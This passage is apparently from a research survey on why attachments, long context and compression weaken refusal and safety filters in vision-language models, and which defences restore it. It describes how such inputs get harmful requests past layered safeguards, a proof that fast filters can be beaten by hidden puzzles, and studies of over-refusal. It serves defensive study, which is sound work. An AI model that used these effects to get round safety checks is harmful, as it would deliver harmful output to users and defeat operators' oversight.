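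The models usually found harmful sentences most reliably at the beginning of a list and least reliably at the end, where many RAG prompts put the user's question. They also recognised explicit abuse more easily than implied abuse. The experiment is indirect evidence about filters, because a harm classifier has the simpler job of giving one verdict on the whole input, and a list of unrelated sentences isn't much like a real document.

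All three studies used text. They don't show whether a blank image would affect a classifier that reads pictures and requests together.

### When two safeguards fail together

Operators often combine filters with trained refusal so that one can catch what the other misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate how much this depends on the safeguards failing independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, they fail together 10% of the time, as often as a single safeguard would.

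The following example combines measured refusal rates with an invented filter. Suppose a filter reads only the request and misses 10% of harmful requests. Behind it is MiMo-VL-7B with reasoning off, whose refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 93.9% to 69.6% when Zhang and colleagues added a blank image. The model therefore fails to refuse 6.1% of the requests without the image and 30.4% with it. If the two safeguards fail independently, the share that gets past both is

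without the image: 10% × 6.1% = 0.61%

with the image: 10% × 30.4% = 3.04%

Out of 10,000 harmful requests, the number that get past both safeguards rises about fivefold, from 61 to 304, even though the filter works as well as before.

Now suppose that the filter reads everything and that the accompanying input raises its miss rate by 7.3 percentage points, the average increase She and colleagues found with documents. The filter then misses 17.3%, and the number rises to 526. No experiment has measured both changes with the same input, so 526 only illustrates how the two effects combine.

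The accompanying input is now a common cause of failure for both safeguards. Suppose half of the harmful requests come alone and half come with that input. On average, the filter misses 13.65% of the requests and the model fails to refuse 18.25%. An operator who multiplied these averages would expect 249 out of 10,000 requests to get through. The actual number is about 293, the average of 61 for requests that come alone and 526 for those with the input, because both safeguards are weaker on the same half of the requests.

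That difference is fairly small. An operator who tested both safeguards only on requests sent alone would make a much larger error, expecting 61 requests to get through when 293 would.

The difficulty of the requests can link the failures even more strongly. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a result by Eckhardt and Lee that differences in difficulty are enough to make independently developed systems fail together. Suppose that 90% of harmful requests are blatant and 10% are borderline, and that the safeguards fail at these invented rates when an image is present:

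| | Filter misses | Model fails to refuse | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant requests | 2% | 25% | 0.5% |
| Borderline requests | 82% | 79% | 64.8% |
| All harmful requests | 10% | 30.4% | 6.9% |

The filter and the model have the same overall failure rates as before and still fail independently within each row. But 693 out of 10,000 requests now get past both, up from 304 in the earlier calculation, and most of the 693 are borderline.

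Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two safeguards that judge the same input:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between the failures. Multiplying the rates is correct only when ρ is zero. In the example with blatant and borderline requests, ρ is about 0.28. The next table shows the effect of a similar correlation, 0.3.

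| Situation | Filter misses | Model fails to refuse | Get through per 10,000 if ρ = 0 | Get through per 10,000 if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 10% | 6.1% | 61 | 276 |
| Image added, filter reads only the request | 10% | 30.4% | 304 | 718 |
| Harmless input added, filter reads everything | 17.3% | 30.4% | 526 | 1,048 |

A correlation of 0.3 is plausible. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* describes an earlier study of safeguards under attack, which found correlations from 0.30 to 0.75. Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that safeguards didn't fail independently, and that the difficulty of the harmful behaviours explained much of the association. Both results come from deliberate attacks, so the correlation could differ for harmless attachments.

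The filter still helps when its failures are correlated with the model's. In the table's second row, the model alone would let 3,040 requests through. The filter stops about three quarters of them when ρ is 0.3, compared with 90% if the failures were independent.

Because not every answer is harmful, these numbers are an upper limit on the harm.

### A proof that some filters must fail

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that no efficient prompt filter can protect certain models. Their main theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there can be a model, and a second source of prompts that make this model produce harmful output, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

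The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of computing time to solve. A classic puzzle asks for

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large primes. The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can use them as a shortcut. Anyone else has to square r over and over, t times in all, and can't speed this up by using more computers. In the proof, the solution is the key to an encrypted harmful instruction inside a prompt that looks ordinary. The model has time to solve the puzzle and read the instruction, but the filter doesn't.

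The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist.
- The filter runs much faster than the model. This is realistic, because a filter as large as the model would be expensive.
- The filter's developers can send prompts to the model while they train the filter, but the filter has no full access to the model's weights when it runs.
- The model has the unusual habit of solving hidden puzzles and obeying the instructions inside them.

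The last assumption is the hardest to accept. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that such a model is contrived, but argue that weaknesses that looked artificial in theory have led to real attacks before, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016.

In stronger versions of the theorem, even a filter with much more computing time can fail if the model shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key of its own. Another theorem covers output filters. For any model, there can be a second model of similar speed and a definition of harm for which no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's outputs.

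The proof doesn't explain why filters miss harmful requests that come with a blank image. In the proof, the harmful instruction is hidden in the prompt, so a filter with enough time could find it. A blank image contains nothing to find, so extra time wouldn't help a filter that reads only the image. This follows from Bayes' rule and doesn't depend on cryptography or a specially built model.

The request that comes with the image isn't encrypted either. A fast filter can read it, so the theorem doesn't imply that such requests must get through. Whether they do depends on how well the filter judges the request, whether it also reads the added material, and how the model handles requests the filter lets through.

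## Which defences work when there is no harmful content to detect?

The most dependable defence is to remove any attachment the request doesn't need, because the model then receives the same input as if nothing had been attached. An operator who can't tell whether the attachment matters can instead train the model differently, correct its activations, check the request separately or check the answer. Several of these methods restore refusals of harmful requests, but some do it by making the model stricter with everyone.

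The price of strictness can be high. When Zhang and colleagues sent text alone to MiMo-VL-7B with reasoning off, it refused 93.9% of harmful requests and 43.6% of harmless ones. With a blank image it refused 69.6% and 20.2%, which gives a d' of about 1.35. A defence that cancelled the image's effect would bring back both text-only rates. A defence that only lowered the threshold until the model again refused 93.9% of harmful requests would leave d' at 1.35, so the model would refuse this share of harmless ones:

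Φ(z(93.9%) − 1.35) = Φ(1.55 − 1.35) ≈ 58%

Φ, the normal distribution function, converts a distance in standard deviations back into a rate. The two defences would get the same score in an experiment with only harmful requests.

### Training with pictures

Clean and Mixed, the two LLaVA-1.5 checkpoints that a blank image moves in opposite directions, come from *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024), a paper on safety training for vision-language models. Zong and colleagues first tested how training a language model to accept pictures affects its refusals, by sending text-only requests to Vicuna-7B and to LLaVA-1.5-7B, the vision model built on it. They then used Llama Guard to search LLaVA's training data, found 247 unsafe samples, removed the harmful material and retrained the model to produce Clean. The download page, VLGuard's *llava-v1.5-7b-Clean*,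 gives the same description. Clean was therefore trained without any added safety examples.

The table converts their XSTest results into refusal rates, d', and c. XSTest contains 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound risky.

| Model, text only | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 90.5% | 26.0% | 1.95 | −0.33 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.5% | 8.8% | 1.98 | 0.36 |
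| LLaVA-1.5-7B Clean | 77.5% | 16.9% | 1.71 | 0.10 |

Learning to handle pictures made the model more lenient even when no picture was present, but hardly changed its ability to separate the two kinds of request (d'). Cleaning the data undid part of the added leniency. The lower d' for Clean could be due to chance, given so few requests.

To restore refusal, Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, a training set of about 3,000 examples with 2,000 pictures. Each of its 1,023 safe pictures comes with one harmless and one harmful instruction, and each of its 977 harmful pictures comes with a single instruction and an explanation of the harm. Developers can add VLGuard to a model's usual training data, which produces a Mixed model, or train a finished model further on it, which is called post-hoc training. Clean and Mixed may differ in more than the VLGuard examples, since removing harmful samples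 is described only for Clean.

By Liu and colleagues' measure, both kinds of VLGuard training almost eliminated LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe answers when the model was given a blank image. The model's scores on two ordinary picture tests stayed about the same or rose.

The drawback of Mixed shows on harmless requests that sound risky. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Mixed was stricter than Clean on these requests but no better at recognising harm. Its c, which is lower when a model is stricter, was −0.65 with text alone and −1.13 with a blank image, compared with 0.25 and 1.10 for Clean. The gap between the two checkpoints was therefore 0.90 with text and 2.23 with the image. But d', which measures how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, stayed between 0.96 and 1.12 in all four cases.

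This is probably because each model learned what kind of response usually follows a picture. Clean's training with pictures consisted mostly of ordinary questions and helpful answers, so a picture became a cue to answer. Every refusal that VLGuard adds comes with a picture, so for Mixed a picture became a cue to refuse. VLGuard's harmful instructions also relate to their pictures, so the training includes few examples of irrelevant pictures. A more direct remedy would pair harmful and harmless requests with irrelevant pictures and train the model to respond as it does without the pictures.

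### Refusals with reasons

Post-hoc training has a similar side effect in newer models. Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, trained Qwen2-VL-7B on VLGuard and then sent it safe instructions in three forms. It refused 17.6% of them as plain text, 32.6% with a related picture and 42.2% with a white image. For InternVL2.5-8B, the figures were 38.0%, 42.5% and 48.7%. Qwen2-VL-7B's score on questions about several pictures also fell from 62.9% to 45.8%. Most of the failed answers the researchers examined began with "I'm sorry".

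Ding and colleagues suspected that the stock refusals in the training data were the problem. They had a larger model rewrite the responses to the 2,000 unsafe examples so that each one first explained why the input was unsafe. They then tested the models on MSSBench, which pairs the same instruction with pictures that make it either safe or dangerous to follow. A good model helps in the safe situation and warns the user in the dangerous one.

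| Model and training | Correct in unsafe situations | Correct in safe situations | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, original | 5.0% | 99.2% | 0.8 |
| with stock refusals | 62.1% | 64.4% | 0.7 |
| with reasons | 23.0% | 91.2% | 0.6 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, original | 3.0% | 99.7% | 0.8 |
| with stock refusals | 60.3% | 63.3% | 0.6 |
| with reasons | 35.4% | 88.3% | 0.8 |

The last column counts each incorrect response in a safe situation as a false alarm. Its values barely change within either model, so the reasons mostly moved the threshold part of the way back. But they also repaired most of the damage to ordinary ability, and Qwen2-VL-7B's score on questions about several pictures recovered to 61.8%. Ding and colleagues also conclude that the rewritten responses don't solve the harder problem, because the pictures in VLGuard seldom require reasoning about how text and picture combine.

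The rule for pictures seems to apply to text too. In the training mix that failed in the 2024 *LongSafety* project, every long example was an ordinary task, much as every example with a picture was in Clean's training. Long safety examples would need matching long harmless ones, or the model could learn to refuse requests because they are long.

### Tying refusal to harmfulness

Ordinary safety training rewards refusals without controlling what the model bases them on. HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), which Chua and colleagues introduced in July 2026, directly trains the model's separate internal signals for harmfulness and refusal.

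HARC measures each signal as a cosine similarity:

p_harm = cos(activation at the request's last token, harmfulness direction)

p_ref = cos(activation at the template token, refusal direction)

For a harmful request, training lowers the quantity

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

and for a harmless one it lowers

max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

The margin m is the strength that both signals should reach on harmful requests. Suppose m is 0.5 and a harmful request gives a p_harm of 0.6 and a p_ref of 0.1. The first term is then zero and the second is 0.4, so training raises only the refusal signal, as it should for a model that recognises harm but doesn't act on it.

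HARC applies the same terms to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the answer, in case the model detects the harm only after it has started answering. Two more terms train the model to refuse explicitly and keep its answers to harmless requests close to those of the original model. Because training changes the activations, HARC recomputes the directions every 200 steps. After training, the two directions were more similar in the trained layers and in the layers after them.

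Chua and colleagues tested HARC against four known attacks that reword or disguise a harmful request. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data and with RepBend, another method that reshapes activations. All figures are percentages.

| Model and training | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless refused, XSTest | Harmless refused, CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0 | 10.9 | 7.4 |
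| ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7 | 23.9 | 27.5 |
| RepBend | 7.8 | 87.8 | 80.5 |
| HARC | 9.2 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 63.2 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
| RepBend | 1.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| HARC | 13.3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |

HARC stopped most of the attacks with little or no increase in over-refusal, and the models' average scores on ordinary tasks held steady. RepBend's low attack success rate came mostly from refusing nearly everything. Unlike the ordinary fine-tuning it was compared with, HARC also trains the model to stay close to its original behaviour on harmless requests, and this alone could account for much of the difference in over-refusal.

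HARC can only strengthen a harmfulness signal that already exists. An attack that disguises a harmful request as a programming task left hardly any such signal, and HARC reduced its success rate on Llama only from 35% to 29%. Anyone with access to the weights can also undo HARC's training with about 160 harmful examples.

Chua and colleagues tested only text models and leave models that accept pictures to future work. HARC may help when a picture comes after the request, because the picture can't change the harmfulness signal at the request's last token, and refusal can still be tied to that signal. But HARC trains the template tokens on inputs without pictures, so a picture might break the tie. The refusal signal in Kimi-VL and LLaVA Mixed barely moved when a blank image changed their refusals, so a method that works through that signal may have little effect on them.

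### Correcting the activations

An operator with access to a model's activations can also correct them while the model runs, without training it again. Liu and colleagues proposed a method called CMRM (Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation), which estimates how a meaningless picture changes the activations and takes that change away:

corrected h = h(request + picture) + α [h(request) − h(request + meaningless picture)]

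Here h is the activation at the last input token, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. The idea is to keep what the picture shows and remove the effect of a picture being there at all. (The final formula in the paper has the opposite sign, presumably by mistake, since it would push the activation further from its text-only value.)

The correction has two versions. The shared version computes one main direction of change from a set of requests. The individual version computes the change for each request, which requires running the model again on the text alone and on the text with a meaningless picture. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to the VLSafe requests.

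| Model | Picture | No correction | Shared | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Original | 61.5 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Blank | 56.9 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Original | 31.8 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Blank | 38.5 | 7.2 | 2.3 |
| ShareGPT4V | Original | 57.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| ShareGPT4V | Blank | 52.4 | 1.6 | 5.5 |

Most of these rates are close to those for requests sent alone (1.9%, 0.7% and 4.1%). On ScienceQA, a set of science questions with pictures, LLaVA-1.5-7B lost about 2 points and the other two models lost at most 1.5.

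The individual version succeeds with a blank image, but that is an easy test. If the attached picture is the same as the meaningless one and α is 1, the two picture terms cancel and the corrected activation is h(request), which the operator could also get by deleting the picture. The original pictures are a better test because the method has to keep some information while removing the rest.

Liu and colleagues don't report how often the corrected models refuse harmless requests. In principle the method should add few such refusals, because it moves the model back towards its text-only behaviour whichever way the image had shifted it. The experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B supports this, since removing the average change caused by the image made that model refuse fewer harmless requests.

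### Does a correction carry over to other models?

Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, tested corrections of this kind on five models, at an early, a middle and a late layer of each. They chose requests that the models refused as text, added attack images and then subtracted a vector at one layer:

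corrected h = h − ‖Δh‖ · û

The vector û is the average change that a harmless picture makes, scaled to length one, and ‖Δh‖ is the size of the change for the current request. The control was to subtract a random vector of the same length.

At LLaVA-1.5-7B's middle layer, the attack images lowered refusal from 100% to 15.9%. The correction raised it to 61.9%, while the random vector left it unchanged. The correction clearly beat the random vector in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and layer. It raised refusal by 54 to 79 points at the late layers but by only 6 to 29 at the early layers. Harmless pictures and attack images pushed the activations in similar directions, so an operator can calibrate the correction in a few minutes with 50 to 97 harmless examples.

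A second run compared this correction with three alternatives and gave lower figures for it than the first run did. One alternative subtracts a refusal direction computed from text. Another subtracts only the part of the change that distinguishes attack images from harmless ones. The last adds an emphatic instruction to ignore the image. The table gives refusal rates in percent, with the corrections applied at the late layer.

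| Model | Attack image | Picture's change removed | Text refusal direction | Attack-specific change removed | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.5 | 52.3 | 33.8 | 70.8 | 27.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 21.5 | 36.9 | 47.7 | 76.9 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.3 | 64.6 | 44.6 | 50.8 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 20.8 | 43.8 | 52.1 | 89.6 | 47.9 |
| Pixtral-12B | 21.3 | 74.5 | 68.1 | 53.2 | 76.6 |

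No method was best for every model. Yin and colleagues name the text refusal direction after CMRM, but the method Liu and colleagues describe is closer to removing the change the picture causes. The attack-specific correction did best on three models, but it targets the difference between attack images and harmless ones, so there is little reason to expect it to help with a blank image.

The effect of the instruction to ignore the image depended heavily on its wording. On Pixtral, a plain request changed the refusal rate by at most 4 points, while an emphatic one raised it by 52 to 63 points. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, both moved the activations further from their text-only values, so the instruction doesn't seem to undo the image's effect there. It may instead make a model more cautious.

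LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B were the one pair of models whose activations had the same size, and neither model's correction helped the other. The directions for the two models were almost perpendicular. An operator therefore has to calibrate again for each model. The result doesn't show that pictures affect the two models by different mechanisms, because separately trained models wouldn't be expected to store the same information in the same coordinates.

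Three weaknesses make the size of the benefit uncertain. The main measure checks for typical refusal phrases at the start of the answer. When another language model judged the answers instead, the models refused 81% to 95% of the requests with the attack images even before the correction, which added an average of 8 percentage points instead of 41. The audit also has no harmless requests that sound risky. It tests for side effects by measuring accuracy on multiple-choice questions about pictures, but the figures for removing the picture's change and for the text refusal direction are identical in all 30 comparisons. Two different corrections are unlikely to produce identical results, so at least one set of figures is doubtful.

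### Removing the attachment or judging the request alone

Software can recognise a blank image by checking whether all its pixels are the same, and delete it. Everyday photographs are harder to filter because the system has to determine whether the request needs them. Removing an unneeded photograph returns refusal to its text-only rate without retraining or access to the model's activations, but if the system removes one that the request needs, the user gets an answer that ignores their picture. Retrieved documents are harder still to filter, because a search program selects them for relevance and relevant documents can weaken refusal too.

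Hiding the attachment from the model is less reliable than deleting it. When Zhang and colleagues blocked attention to the image, MiMo-VL refused more harmless requests than it did with text alone.

An operator who wants to keep the attachment can first run the request through the model without it, and continue with the full input only if the model doesn't refuse. The refusal rate then can't fall below the text-only rate, apart from small variations between runs. For LLaVA-1.5 Clean with a blank image, refusals of harmful requests would rise from 29.3% to at least 61.8%, and refusals of harmless ones from 4.8% to at least 20.9%. These figures follow from the text-only results, and nobody has tested this arrangement as a defence. It doesn't help when the image makes a model stricter, because the second run would still produce the extra refusals. Every request that passes the first run also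 needs a second one.

The same separation helps filters. Chen, Wu and Hu's classifiers worked better when they were given only the harmful part of a long input, but the researchers already knew which part that was. An operator knows only which part the user typed.

Judging a request by its text alone fails when the context changes its meaning. Asking how to practise golf swings is harmless alongside a picture of a golf course but dangerous alongside one of a crowded room. A check that uses only the text must give the same result in both cases, so its d' (a measure of how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones) is zero on such questions.

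Training on text alone has a similar limit. After Ding and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL-7B text-only safety training, it responded correctly in 3.8% of the unsafe situations in MSSBench, down from 5.0%. Context can also make a request safer. "How do I kill it?" may sound violent on its own, but it is an ordinary question when accompanied by a log from a frozen program.

A separate check of the request should therefore add to a check of the whole input rather than replace it. But using both causes more false alarms. If one check wrongly blocks 4% of harmless requests and the other independently blocks 5%, together they block 1 − 0.96 × 0.95 = 8.8%.

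### Compressing the context

If length weakens refusal, shortening the context might help. One way to shorten it is context compression, in which an encoder turns a text into a small set of vectors that the model reads instead of the original tokens. Developers train the encoder to keep enough information for the model to reconstruct the text.

Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, found that a compressed request can keep its meaning but be much less likely to trigger a refusal. They tested four models with two kinds of encoder, ICAE and ARC. ICAE produces a fixed number of vectors, while ARC produces a number that varies with the text. The table gives refusal rates on 156 harmful prompts.

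| Model | Encoder | Full text | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | ICAE | 62.8% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | ARC | 20.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | ICAE | 97.4% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC | 96.2% | 36.5% |

Refusal also fell on two public sets of harmful prompts. Nguyen and Lin measured the refusal signal at the end of the input in the two models with ICAE. Harmful requests that the models normally refused produced a strong signal as full text, but after compression the signal resembled that of requests the models answer. They attribute this to the encoder's training, which rewards preserving meaning but not the features that trigger a refusal.

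They could restore much of the lost refusal by editing the compressed vectors. They compressed each training prompt twice, once as written and once with an added sentence saying that it violated safety guidelines, and computed the average difference Δₖ for each vector k. They then changed the vectors for a new prompt to

m′ₖ = mₖ + α pₖ Δₖ

where pₖ is a small classifier's estimate that the vector carries unsafe intent and α sets the strength. On AdvBench, a public set of harmful prompts, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 20.4% to 81.2% at the highest strength, above the 62.7% for uncompressed text. Refusals of safe prompts stayed near zero, but without the classifier they rose substantially. The original models refused none of these safe prompts, so they are too easy to show whether the method causes over-refusal near the border. The defence also depends on a classifier finding harm in the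 request, which compression hadn't removed.

In these experiments the encoder compressed the entire request, but most systems compress only a long document and leave the user's question as ordinary text. The results give operators good reason to keep the request itself out of the encoder and to measure refusal again after adding compression, but they don't show that compressing a harmless attachment weakens refusal.

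### Checking the answer

An output filter can catch cases that a check of the attachment would miss, because a harmful answer contains harmful content even if the attachment that led to it was a blank image. The filter needs the question as well as the answer, because it can't judge a reply such as "yes, the second one works better" alone. It doesn't always need the attachment, and leaving that out avoids the errors that She and colleagues found when they added harmless documents to a classifier's input. But without the attachment, the filter can miss exchanges that are harmful only in light of a picture or document, as can a filter that judges the request alone.

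The work on HARC suggests that monitoring a model's activations while it writes its answer is promising, because in some attacks the harmfulness signal was strong at that stage. Such a monitor could in principle stop a harmful answer early. It wouldn't catch every attack, because the signal was weaker for requests disguised as programming tasks.

An output filter becomes more useful when an attachment weakens the model, while its false alarms stay about the same. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and its filter catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones. A model that behaves like MiMo-VL-7B with reasoning off would fail to refuse 61 of the harmful requests when they come alone and 304 when each comes with a blank image. If all those answers are harmful, the filter stops about 55 of the 61 and 274 of the 304. In both cases it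 wrongly blocks up to about 5,000 harmless answers, most of them to requests with no unusual attachment.

Output filters can't fix over-refusal. If a picture makes the model refuse a legitimate question, there is no answer for the filter to pass. Only a defence that changes the input or the model can help that user.

### Testing a defence

Zhang and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations of vision-language models include an image without content, use both harmful and harmless requests, and report the two results together. They also recommend comparing any attack that uses a picture with this baseline before attributing the result to the picture's content. Defences need the same comparison, because a method that works against attack images may be removing either something specific to those images or the effect of having any picture at all.

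A full test of a defence would send each request in four forms, with the defence off and then on: alone, with a blank image, with an everyday photograph, and with matched filler in the image's position. That makes eight answers per request, or 15,792 for the 1,974 requests that Zhang and colleagues used, which is well below the number of answers they collected.

In MiMo-VL-7B with reasoning off, filler text weakened refusal nearly as much as the image did. A correction that targets pictures could therefore score well on that model and leave it just as weak when someone attaches a long text. Some models, such as GLM-4.6V-Flash with reasoning off, react much more strongly to the photograph than to a blank image. An attacker can choose whichever attachment works best, so an evaluation should report the worst result as well as the average.

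For each form, the report should give the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, d', c, and the number of requests that switched in each direction. Small samples can hide a real change. If a share s of n requests switch and the switches nearly balance, the margin of error on the change in the refusal rate is about

1.96 × √(s / n)

When 20% of requests switch outcome, the margin of error is 9 percentage points for 100 requests, 3.4 for 655 and 2.4 for 1,319. A test with 100 harmless requests could therefore fail to detect a defence's 5-point increase in refusals.

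The results apply to one version of a model in one setup. An operator who changes the model version, turns on reasoning, moves the image or starts compressing documents should rerun the test with the filters on and with the attachments that the service adds automatically.
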